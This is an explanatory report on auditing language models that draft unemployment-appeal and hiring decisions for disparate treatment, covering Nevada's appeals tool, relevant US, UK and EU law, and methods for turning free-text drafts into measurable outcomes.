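# Auditing language models that draft eligibility and case decisions for disparate treatment

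## What the models draft and what disparate treatment means

Auditing a language model for disparate treatment means testing whether what it writes about a person changes because of their race, sex, disability or another legally protected trait. This testing matters most when the text is used to make a decision. Benefits offices, social care departments and employers now use language models to summarise files, recommend outcomes and write decision letters, usually for an official or manager to approve. Here, a draft is the text a model writes for a case before a person approves it.

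Few files give a protected trait as a reason for anything, but nearly all contain group signals. These are details that suggest a protected trait, such as a first name, a pronoun, a dialect phrase or a club membership. An audit tries to find out whether these signals affect the draft and, through it, the decision.

### What a language model does with a case file

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. To get a draft, an office sends the model the case file with instructions, such as to summarise the evidence and recommend a decision. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the draft is complete. The claimant's name, the employer's complaint and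 the wording of the statute all enter the same calculation, and any of them can shift the probabilities. The model contains no eligibility formula that an auditor could print out and check.

General training gives a model uneven knowledge of any one state's unemployment law, so many offices add a search step. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a database for passages relevant to the case and adds them to the model's input along with the case file. This reduces invented law but doesn't eliminate it. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* cited a study by Yale and Stanford researchers in which commercial legal research tools of this type gave wrong or misleading answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. Those tools were from 2024, and current models are much stronger.

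### Nevada's appeals tool

One example is Nevada, where the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation runs the state's unemployment insurance. When someone appeals a benefits decision, a state employee called an appeals referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony, and writes a decision. During the pandemic, new claims rose from about 20,000 a week to 200,000, and the backlog of appeals passed 40,000, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The department began working with Google on a drafting tool in September 2023.

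The tool processes the hearing transcript and the documents in the appeal. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), describes the output as summaries and recommendations that identify the relevant legal elements. Gizmodo reported that the tool can recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. Its retrieval database holds Nevada unemployment law and previous appeals cases. The referee signs and issues the document if they agree with it. Otherwise they revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy.

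Officials and vendors have been careful about what to call this output. The Nevada Legislature's *Joint Interim Standing Committee on Commerce and Labor Draft Minutes* (2024) record Google's representatives telling lawmakers that the product returns a summary and a recommendation and makes no decisions. News reports often call the same output a "ruling". Both descriptions are fair, because the document is only a recommendation until the referee signs it, but a referee who agrees with it can sign it without writing anything more.

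### One appeal from hearing to signature

In a hypothetical case, a hotel housekeeper quit after her employer moved her to night shifts. The agency denied her benefits, saying she had left voluntarily without good cause, and she appealed. A tool like Nevada's may generate the whole draft in one run, but separating the stages is useful because signals of group membership can enter differently at each one.

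The hearing takes place on Zoom, and software transcribes the recording. The transcript includes the claimant's name and reflects her way of speaking. Her testimony may also contain facts that point to a protected trait, such as being a single mother with nobody to watch her children at night. If the software makes more mistakes with her accent than with others, she is harmed before the language model drafts anything, because the model receives a garbled version of her evidence.

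The model then summarizes the hearing. A Nevada hearing can last up to five hours, so the summary leaves most of it out. Suppose the housekeeper testified that she had asked her manager twice for day shifts. A model might include that fact when the name in the file suggests one ethnic group and omit it when the name suggests another, even though everything in both summaries would be accurate.

The decision rests on findings of fact about whether she asked for day shifts and whether the manager's account is more credible than hers. A group signal could influence those findings. It could also affect which earlier cases the search software retrieves, since the software matches them to the content of the file. A file that mentions childcare may bring up different precedents from one that mentions a long commute, and those precedents reflect whatever habits earlier referees had. A lawyer at Nevada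 Legal Services told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact, so a false finding may survive a court challenge once a referee has signed it.

At the recommendation stage, the draft must recommend either approval or denial. If the evidence is overwhelming, the applicant's name may make no difference. In a close case, a small shift in the model's probabilities is enough to turn an approval into a denial.

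The letter states the result to the claimant, and her name and title appear again at the top. Two letters can deny the same claim, with one explaining which document was missing and the other giving only the conclusion. A claimant who gets the second letter knows less about how to challenge the denial.

A human referee signs last. The referee conducted the hearing and saw and heard the claimant, and so has cues to the claimant's group membership that no transcript contains. The referee may correct a skewed draft or introduce a bias that the draft did not have. Nevada's procedure also makes disagreeing with a draft more work than agreeing, because a disputed draft needs revision and triggers an inquiry.

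Removing names would not close all these routes. Nevada's 2024 policy on AI bars agencies from using personal data that hasn't been anonymised, and the department has said that Google will have no access to personally identifiable information from the hearings. But even without her name, the housekeeper's transcript would still contain her phrasing, references to her children and probably her pronouns.

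### Accuracy, bias checks and current status

The project has cost more and taken longer than the state expected. Edelman, in *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), put the original contract at roughly $1.38 million. By March 2026 the total price had reached $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Officials had hoped to launch within months of approving the contract in August 2024, but accuracy problems delayed them. When staff tested the tool on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said his staff had fixed both problems.

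The contract required a 90 percent success rate, measured as the share of the tool's decisions that state workers judged correct. A tool can meet that target with very different error rates for different groups. Suppose it decides 1,000 appeals, 800 from one group and 200 from another, and gets 100 wrong. If 60 of the errors fall on the larger group and 40 on the smaller, the tool meets the target with an error rate of 7.5 percent for the larger group and 20 percent for the smaller. Because state workers judge which decisions are correct, a biased decision would also count as correct if they shared the tool's bias.

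The department's IT administrator, Carl Stanfield, told Gizmodo that a governance committee would meet weekly during development and quarterly after launch to monitor the system for bias and hallucinations (fluent but false statements), but he did not describe a test. The department's award entry lists "Case Consistency & Equity" as "Significantly Improved" but gives no measurements and no breakdown by race, sex or any other trait. Even proven consistency would be weak evidence of equity, since a tool can apply the same skew to every case.

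The published accounts also disagree about when the tool went into use. In May 2025 Stanfield described it to Route Fifty as part of the normal process, and that year's award entry claimed that it had cut turnaround times by up to 75 percent. Yet in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that the department was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks (also carried by AP, 2026). Perhaps the 2025 figures came from trials, though neither 2025 account mentions one. By September 2026 the department had begun using the tool in appeals, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). State senator Dina Neal said then that nobody had reviewed where the system had failed or where automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's output, might have occurred. A legislative committee has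 approved a request to draft a bill on transparency and bias in automated decisions, which lawmakers will take up in the session starting in February 2027.

Estimates of the time saved have also shrunk. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported that officials in 2024 expected the tool to cut the time for a ruling from an average of three hours to five minutes. In 2025 Stanfield said that the draft took two minutes and the referee's check another three to five. By March 2026 a spokesperson put the human check at 10 to 30 minutes, compared with 10 minutes to several hours for the process without AI. By those figures, the tool saves a lot of time in long cases but may add time in short ones. The figures also don't show how closely a referee will examine any given draft.

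Claimants cannot be relied on to spot disparate treatment. The state does not ask for their consent, and *Wrong answers, faster*, a critical opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, noted that it was unclear whether the department would tell them that an AI tool had processed their appeal. A claimant who knew would still see only one letter and could not tell what it would have contained if they had a different name.

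### Other uses in benefits and hiring

Some AI systems in benefits offices don't write drafts about people. Ohio used generative AI to produce a plain-language version of the 470-page policy manual that its unemployment adjudicators had worked from. StateTech's *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews* (2026) reported that this cut research time by about 30 percent. The new text is the same for every claimant, so it cannot change with a claimant's name, though it can contain errors, and a badly simplified rule could hurt one group more than another. A staff chatbot is harder to classify, because its answer becomes part of a draft if an adjudicator types in details of a live case and pastes the answer into the file.

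Other states are using AI at other points in the process. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reported in 2026 that New Hampshire was working with Google's Gemini to make it easier for people to submit information when they start an unemployment claim, and that Florida lawmakers had budgeted for an AI system to check eligibility for food assistance. The Florida system would directly affect individual outcomes, whether or not it writes letters. In social care, note-taking tools turn recorded visits into case records.

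In hiring, the file is a job application. An employer can give a model a CV and a job description and ask for a summary, a recommendation on whether to interview, or a rejection email. The stages resemble those of the housekeeper's appeal, except that there is often no hearing, so the model may process the application before anyone has met the candidate. CVs also contain many signals of group membership. These can include the applicant's name, a women's rugby team, a religious charity, or a graduation year that indicates the applicant's age.

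### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment is treating a person differently because of a protected trait. For example, a tool might reliably recommend benefits for a man but not for a woman when their files describe the same resignation in the same words, except that one calls the claimant "Mr" and the other "Ms". Two versions of a case file that differ only in a group signal, like these, are a matched pair.

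Disparate impact arises when a rule or tool that is neutral on its face produces worse outcomes for a protected group without adequate justification. Suppose an office instructs its tool to treat leaving a job for lack of childcare as quitting without good cause. The instruction applies to everyone, but if 30 of every 100 women who appeal left for that reason, and only 10 of every 100 men, it will lead to denials for a larger share of women. Whether this is disparate impact depends on the justification, such as whether a statute requires the rule. Current law handles disparate impact separately from disparate treatment, and statisticians have several competing formulas for measuring unfairness between groups.

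A tool can show disparate treatment without disparate impact, or the reverse. The childcare instruction produces a gap between men and women without treating them differently, since changing the claimant's sex in the file does not change the denial.

The reverse case, disparate treatment with equal selection rates, is easier to miss. A selection rate is the share of a group's cases that receive the favourable outcome. Imagine 100 men and 100 women with equally strong appeals, of whom 60 in each group ought to win. The tool denies five deserving men who quit to look after a sick parent and five deserving women whose employers fired them for shouting at a supervisor. It would have approved each of these ten people if the same file had come from someone of the other sex. Both groups end up with a selection rate of 55 percent, so comparing the rates would not reveal that ten people lost benefits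 because of their sex.

### Why text is harder to audit than a score

Older automated systems in benefits offices often produced a number, such as a risk score or an allotment of care hours. They could be opaque too. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of home care, told Axios that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how it worked. Even so, an auditor can change one input to such a formula, run it again and subtract one result from the other.

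The same decision can be worded in many ways. For example, "the claimant has not shown good cause" and "the claimant's worries were understandable, but the evidence falls short" both deny the claim. An auditor who counts every change of wording as a difference will find differences everywhere. But counting only approvals and denials misses drafts that cast doubt on one claimant's honesty and not on another's.

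The model also usually picks each fragment partly at random, so the same file can produce two different drafts and, in a close case, two different recommendations. Operators can often reduce the randomness, though some variation may remain. If the housekeeper loses under one name and wins under another, an auditor cannot tell from a single comparison whether the name caused the difference. The auditor first needs to measure the noise floor, which is how much the output changes when the same file is rerun.

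A draft can also do harm by omitting information. If a summary leaves out the housekeeper's two requests for day shifts, there is no offensive phrase or false statement for a reviewer to catch. The reviewer would notice the omission only by comparing the draft with the full file or with the draft for a matched file. Nevada's testers found a similar problem when the tool failed to gather information from all the appeal documents. Such omissions are an accuracy problem, and they are also evidence of disparate treatment if they occur more often for claimants with certain names.

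Auditors have two main ways to look for such differences. The first is to build matched pairs of files that differ only in the group signal, run both versions through the tool many times and compare the drafts. A consistent gap beyond the noise floor shows that the signal caused it, at least for the files and signals in the test. The second is an outcome-based audit, which examines the decisions that real people received, broken down by group. It covers the referee's part in the decision and the real mix of cases, and it can detect the effect of something like the childcare instruction, which matched pairs would miss. However, it needs reliable data on claimants' traits, which an office may not hold. Real claimants also differ in many ways at once, so a gap in approval rates may come from the tool, the referees or differences in the cases themselves.

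## Settling which legal question the audit must answer

Before an office pays for a test, it needs to know which legal claim it faces and which jurisdiction's law applies, because different tests produce evidence for different claims. A name-swap test runs matched pairs that differ only in the person's name, and it bears mainly on disparate treatment claims. An outcome-based audit compares approval rates by group, which is mainly relevant to disparate impact claims.

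### Treatment and impact claims in US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on job discrimination, bars employers from discriminating against any individual "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate statutes cover age and disability. A worker who claims disparate treatment has to show that the trait caused the decision. Few workers have a document in which the employer admits this, so courts usually follow three steps from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The worker presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer gives a legitimate reason, and the worker tries to prove that the reason is a pretext. A matched pair helps the worker prove pretext. If an employer says it rejected an applicant because of a gap in their CV, but its tool recommends an interview for the same CV under another name, the gap does not explain the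 rejection.

Since 1991 a worker can also win by proving that the trait was "a motivating factor" alongside others, though the remedies are more limited if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. This standard may suit a test in which a name lowers the chance of approval but seldom changes the decision.

Impact claims do not require proof of motive. The Supreme Court recognised them in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high school diploma or a passing test score, which excluded Black workers and did not predict job performance. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes how such a claim now proceeds. The worker must identify a particular practice that causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent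 with business necessity. If it does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

Suppose a tool recommends interviews for 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. The auditor finds that an instruction to mark down career breaks causes most of the gap. Without it, the tool recommends 290 men and 260 women, and they do the job as well as the people it picked before. The original rates show the disparity, the instruction is the particular practice, and the results without it are evidence of an alternative. The original rates alone would leave most of a disparate-impact claim unproved.

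### Whether a model can intend to discriminate

US courts usually describe disparate treatment as intentional. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court wrote that proof of discriminatory motive is critical, but that courts can sometimes infer it from the difference in treatment alone. That inference is easy to draw when a manager chooses between two near-identical applicants, but harder when a model's calculation produced the difference and the manager who approved the draft never thought about race.

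One view is that a matched-pair difference is direct evidence of disparate treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained the "because of" test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes, which is how a matched pair works. Supporters can also cite *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), which held that a battery maker's policy of barring fertile women from jobs involving lead was disparate treatment, even if the company only wanted to protect unborn children. By the same reasoning, a tool that rejects a CV under a woman's name but accepts it under a man's works like an explicit rule, and its user's good motives are no defence.

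The opposing view is that only a person or an organisation can intend anything. Johnson Controls chose its policy, whereas an employer may not know that names affect its software. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans that overwhelmingly favoured men. It held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a course because of its effect on a group, and that knowing about the effect is not enough. *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) seems more helpful to claimants because it made an employer liable for a biased supervisor whose report led someone else to fire a worker, much as a referee might sign a model's skewed draft. But the ruling depended on the supervisor's own hostility and intentions, and a model probably has neither in the legal sense.

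Much depends on whether a learned response to names is more like an explicit rule or a neutral rule with unequal effects. It seems closer to an explicit rule, because the tool reacts to a signal of the trait itself, not something separate like military service. But a name only suggests race or sex, and a court that requires a human motive could reject the claim.

An auditor can prepare for both views by preserving the pair results along with the organisation's records of who chose the model and its instructions, what test results they saw and how they responded. If an office keeps using a tool after a credible test finds a gap, that is better evidence of intent than the gap alone, though under *Feeney* the office could still argue that knowing about the gap is not the same as intending it.

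UK law puts less weight on motive. Its nearest equivalent to disparate treatment is direct discrimination, which the Equality Act 2010 defines as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council offered free swimming to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords found direct discrimination against a 61-year-old man, although the council only wanted to help pensioners. But when a criterion is less closely tied to the protected characteristic, UK courts examine the decision-maker's reasons, including unconscious ones.

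### The federal retreat from impact claims

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims since 2025. President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority in April 2025, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its own regulations under Title VI, which bars race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Title VI matters more than Title VII to people claiming benefits, because Title VII covers only employment. The Supreme Court had already barred private individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001).

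On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the EEOC's impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they impose liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent. The Office reads impact liability as covering only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would presume that selection procedures are job related and require an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Under that reading, an unexplained gap in selection rates would prove little, and a matched-pair result could be stronger evidence because it helps to separate discrimination from innocent causes.

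The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. It also does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law impact claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). The EEOC has moved to rescind its guidelines on selection procedures. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described the proposal as under White House review. In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the reports in which employers break down their workforces by race and sex. Employers that stop collecting this information will find it harder to run an outcome-based audit.

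### *Mobley v. Workday*

Private plaintiffs are still pursuing disparate impact claims over AI hiring tools. In the leading US lawsuit, Derek Mobley and other job applicants are suing Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. After two rounds of motions to dismiss, Mobley proceeded on disparate impact claims concerning race, disability and age, so the case may do little to settle whether a model can have discriminatory intent.

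On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent must depend on the liability of the employers who buy its software. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, the judge rejected this argument and held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activity. She also found that the law can apply to conduct at Workday's California headquarters even when the applicant lives elsewhere. She let a disability claim proceed which alleges that the software can rely on proxies such as medical leave. A test that changes only names would not address that claim. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not obtained permission to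 add it.

At this stage the judge was deciding whether the allegations could support a claim, and she did not find that the software discriminates. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday called the allegations false and said its technology "looks only at job qualifications". That is a weak answer to a proxy claim, because a work history can describe qualifications and also reveal an illness. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately over the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

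An earlier order in the case affects anyone commissioning an audit. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that on 29 May a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. She held that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. But an organisation that wants to cite its testing in its defence will generally have to disclose it.

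### New York City, California and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group) by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Employers must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require ratios for age or disability. The city's rules cover a recommendation to interview only if the employer relies on it alone, weights it above every other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who treats a model's draft as one opinion among several could therefore fall outside the law. A good ratio also does not rule out disparate treatment, which can occur even when selection rates are equal.

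California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated systems, including those that use proxies for protected traits. Under the rules, anti-bias testing or its absence is relevant to a claim or defence, as are the test's quality, scope and recency and the employer's response to the results. The rules do not require every employer to run an audit. Employers must keep related records for four years. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July that state lawmakers were advancing further testing and transparency requirements.

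Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

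Colorado's new law covers hiring and public benefits, but whether it covers a drafting tool depends on what the tool writes. The law exempts a tool used only to summarise, translate, draft or otherwise prepare material that a person will review as part of administrative processing. It covers output that materially influences a decision, including by recommending an outcome. A tool that recommends denying a claim would probably be covered, while one that only summarises the hearing might not be, even if its summaries leave out helpful facts more often for some groups. The duties also fall on a "person doing business in Colorado", which describes an employer or contractor more clearly than a state benefits office.

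When a covered tool contributes to an adverse decision, the organisation must explain the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. The affected person can then request human review, to the extent commercially reasonable, from a trained reviewer who considers the primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and courts in those cases divide fault between the tool's developer and its user.

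### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes systems for filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and assessing eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Developers of these systems must examine their data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, which might include a summarising tool, but it does not exempt systems that profile people.

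These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), now in force, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and benefits systems, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. The regulation cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It also makes auditing easier by widening the legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. That basis already covered developers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems and developers and users of other AI, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. The regulation's stated reasons mention biased eligibility tools that can keep certain groups from public services.

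### Extra duties on public agencies

The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection applies to government bodies. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), unequal results alone do not violate it, and a claimant must trace them to a discriminatory purpose. Courts infer purpose partly from the history of a decision and from departures from normal procedure, so the prompts, contract papers and committee minutes for a tool like Nevada's are also evidence.

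Agencies that cut off benefits must also provide due process. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) required notice with reasons, and a hearing, before a welfare agency stops payments. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) told courts to weigh the person's interest against the government's, considering the risk of a wrong decision and the value of extra safeguards. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluation as Due Process* that agencies need to evaluate AI tools to know this risk, and that adopting one without evaluation likely violates due process. They cite an older automated system in Michigan that accused nearly 40,000 benefits applicants of fraud, with a 93 percent error rate. Their argument is not settled law, but it gives auditors a reason to measure errors as well as gaps between groups, because a tool that is equally wrong about everyone could pass a discrimination test and still violate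 due process.

British public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had breached this duty because it never took reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. A benefits office that bought a drafting tool and relied on the vendor's assurances could face a similar challenge.

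### When correcting a gap is itself disparate treatment

Suppose an audit finds that a hiring tool recommends fewer Black applicants than white ones, and the employer lowers the passing score from 70 to 65 for Black applicants only. A white applicant who scores 67 now loses an interview because of race. Title VII expressly prohibits adjusting scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex on employment-related tests. Telling a model to be more generous to one group raises the same problem. If a government agency gives that instruction, the instruction must also survive strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored method.

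New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had outperformed others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose a disparate-impact case. But the Court accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it fairly for everyone. This is a reason to audit a tool before real applicants depend on it.

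The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats even a race-neutral change as discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. Weeks after the opinion, the EEOC rescinded its affirmative action guidelines (ESG Dive, 2026). The safer repairs change how the tool handles every file, for instance by removing names or dropping an instruction that does not help predict performance. Removing names is easier to defend because its purpose is to give otherwise identical files the same answer, regardless of the effect on overall rates.

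The table pairs each legal question with the audit evidence that bears on it.

| Legal question | Audit evidence that bears on it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did a protected trait cause this decision? (Title VII treatment; UK direct discrimination) | Matched pairs built from the person's own file, with repeat runs to measure the noise floor | Whether a US court will require a human motive |
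| Did officials act with a discriminatory purpose? (equal protection) | Prompts, purchasing records, earlier test results and the response to them, alongside matched pairs | Whether knowing about a gap amounts to purpose |
| Does a particular practice cause an unjustified disparity? (Title VII impact) | Selection rates by group, tests isolating each component, and runs of less harmful alternatives | Whether the practice is job related and necessary |
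| Has the employer met New York City's audit duty? | Independent impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations | Whether the tool treats individuals differently |
| Did the employer test adequately for bias? (California) | Dated test plans, results and records of changes | Whether discrimination occurred despite the testing |
| Does Colorado's law cover the tool, and was the review meaningful? | Decisions with and without the draft, and records of what reviewers read | Whether the decision was discriminatory |
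| Has the developer looked for bias in a high-risk system? (EU, from December 2027) | Examination of the data and results by group, using sensitive data under safeguards | Whether a particular person suffered discrimination |
| Did a UK public body have due regard to equality? | A bias assessment that officials considered before adopting the tool | Whether the tool is in fact biased |
| Did the claimant receive due process? (US agencies) | Error rates, and checks that letters give usable reasons | Whether errors fall more heavily on one group |
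| Does a correction itself discriminate? (*Ricci*) | Matched pairs run again after the change, and records of why the organisation made it | Whether a court will accept a neutral change made to reduce a racial gap |

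## Turning a free-text draft into outcomes that can be measured

To compare 2,000 draft decisions, an auditor needs to decide beforehand which features to record, so that each draft becomes a row in a table. The auditor can find differences only in the recorded features, so these should include more than approval and denial.

### What to record from each draft

The most important item is the recommendation, which usually needs more than two categories. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024) used a language model to extract information from 19,090 UK employment tribunal decisions and sorted the outcomes into "claimant wins", "claimant loses", "claimant partly wins" and "other". One document can also contain several decisions. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025), a study of French custody appeals, counted one ruling per child, which gave 18,937 rulings from 10,306 cases. It left out another 966 that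 did not fit the three main custody arrangements. An auditor who drops unusual outcomes should first check that they are equally common in each group.

If a draft sets an amount or a rank, the auditor should record that number too, because two claimants may both be approved while one gets ten fewer hours of home care than the other. Average scores need more caution, because a gap between groups may not change who is selected. If an employer interviews the top ten of 100 applicants, a two-point gap matters only when it moves someone into or out of the top ten. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (2024) therefore compared common bias scores with the gaps in simulated rounds of selection.

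For findings of fact, the auditor can list the disputed questions in each file before running the tool. In the housekeeper's case, these include whether she asked for day shifts and whether her manager's account is credible. For each question, the auditor then records whether the draft's finding is for her, against her or missing. These records can reveal a difference that is too small to change the recommendation but could still influence the referee.

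Requests for more evidence need their own category. A request for proof of the housekeeper's childcare problem neither approves nor denies her claim, but it delays her payment. The auditor should also note which documents are listed in each request.

To measure hedging, the auditor rates the recommendation and each finding on a simple scale, such as certain, qualified or undecided. Counting words like "may" is not enough, because "may" expresses doubt in "the claimant may have quit voluntarily" but permission in "the claimant may appeal this decision".

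### Forcing an answer, extracting it or averaging runs

Adding an instruction such as "answer only approve or deny" changes the task, though it is the quickest way to get a decision and nearly every run then gives a usable answer. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave three small models the same gender-related questions as multiple choice, as agreement scales and as open questions. The format changed the measured bias enough to reverse some rankings. In one example, a passage made clear that a boy, not a girl, was struggling with maths. One model chose "undetermined" from a list but answered "the boy" when it could write freely.

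Yes-or-no questions can also push answers in one direction. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reworded neutral choices between A and B as yes-or-no questions. In English, this raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent, though the models tested are now old. In a benefits audit, a similar shift could turn close cases into denials in every group and hide a difference between groups.

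Some researchers use the probabilities the model assigns to each option at the first word fragment of its answer, instead of the written answer. This can detect small shifts. However, *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites evidence that the most probable option at that point often differs from the answer the model then writes, and the referee sees only the written answer.

A model's forced choice can also conflict with its written rationale. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) required eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to give a choice and a written rationale in tests about stereotypes. A panel of three models coded the rationales. The choice and the rationale led to different classifications in 34.2 percent of 7,959 responses. Gan and colleagues treat the two as measures of different things, so the result does not show which was right, but it does mean that a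 forced choice cannot replace the reasoning in a full draft.

The two methods sometimes give similar results. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), a study of geopolitical bias, compared forced choices with the answers that seven models gave after a sentence or two of reasoning. The direction of the bias matched for six models, and the seventh was close to neutral with both methods. A forced choice is therefore a reasonable way to screen many files with little compute before testing some of them with full drafts.

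For the main audit, it is better to run the tool exactly as the office does and extract the decision from the finished draft. This preserves what the referee would read, but some drafts will contain no clear decision. As *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) notes, researchers often drop such answers or count them as refusals, which can skew comparisons. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 drafts for each of two groups and approves 500 in each, with 50 unclear drafts in the first group and 150 in the second. If the auditor drops the unclear drafts, the approval rates become 53 and 59 percent, so the second group appears to do better even though both received the same number of approvals.

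The auditor can combine averaging with either method. For example, the auditor runs the same file 20 times and records that the tool approved it 14 times, or 70 percent. If the rate falls to 55 percent under another name, a single run of each version would probably miss the change. But each claimant receives only one draft, and an average of 50 percent doesn't show that the result depends on luck, so the auditor should also keep the individual drafts.

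Repeating one prompt also doesn't show how a model's answers change with the wording. Gan and colleagues found that models changed their choice in 6.3 percent of cases across three identical calls, and in 10.5 percent across three differently worded versions of the same question. When they limited each audit to 200 responses per model, using a single prompt template gave an average error of 10.63 points against the full benchmark, and spreading the responses across many templates reduced it to 1.86 points. An auditor should use the office's own prompt if it is fixed, and a range of wordings if caseworkers type their own instructions.

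### Checking an automated extractor

A large audit needs software, often another language model, to code the drafts. To check it, at least two people should independently code a sample using the same written rules. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa corrects for how easy it is to get high raw agreement when one outcome dominates. Suppose human coders find 20 approvals in 200 drafts. The extractor finds ten of them and wrongly labels five denials as approvals. It agrees with the humans on 92.5 percent of drafts but misses half the approvals, and its kappa is only 0.53. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI companions, reports the same pattern of high agreement and moderate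 kappas.

The choice of sample also affects how closely a model appears to agree with human coders. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a model's kappas with two human coders were 0.91 and 0.80 across 200 responses. The researchers had chosen some of those responses using the model's labels, which can inflate agreement. On the 100 responses they picked at random, the model's kappas were 0.71 and 0.66, while the kappa between the two humans was 0.80.

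An auditor should also check the extractor's errors separately for each group. Suppose a tool approves 600 of 1,000 cases in each group, but the extractor misses 2 percent of approvals in one group and 8 percent in the other. The audit will then show approval rates of 58.8 and 55.2 percent, a gap caused entirely by the extractor. Removing names from the drafts before extraction reduces this risk.

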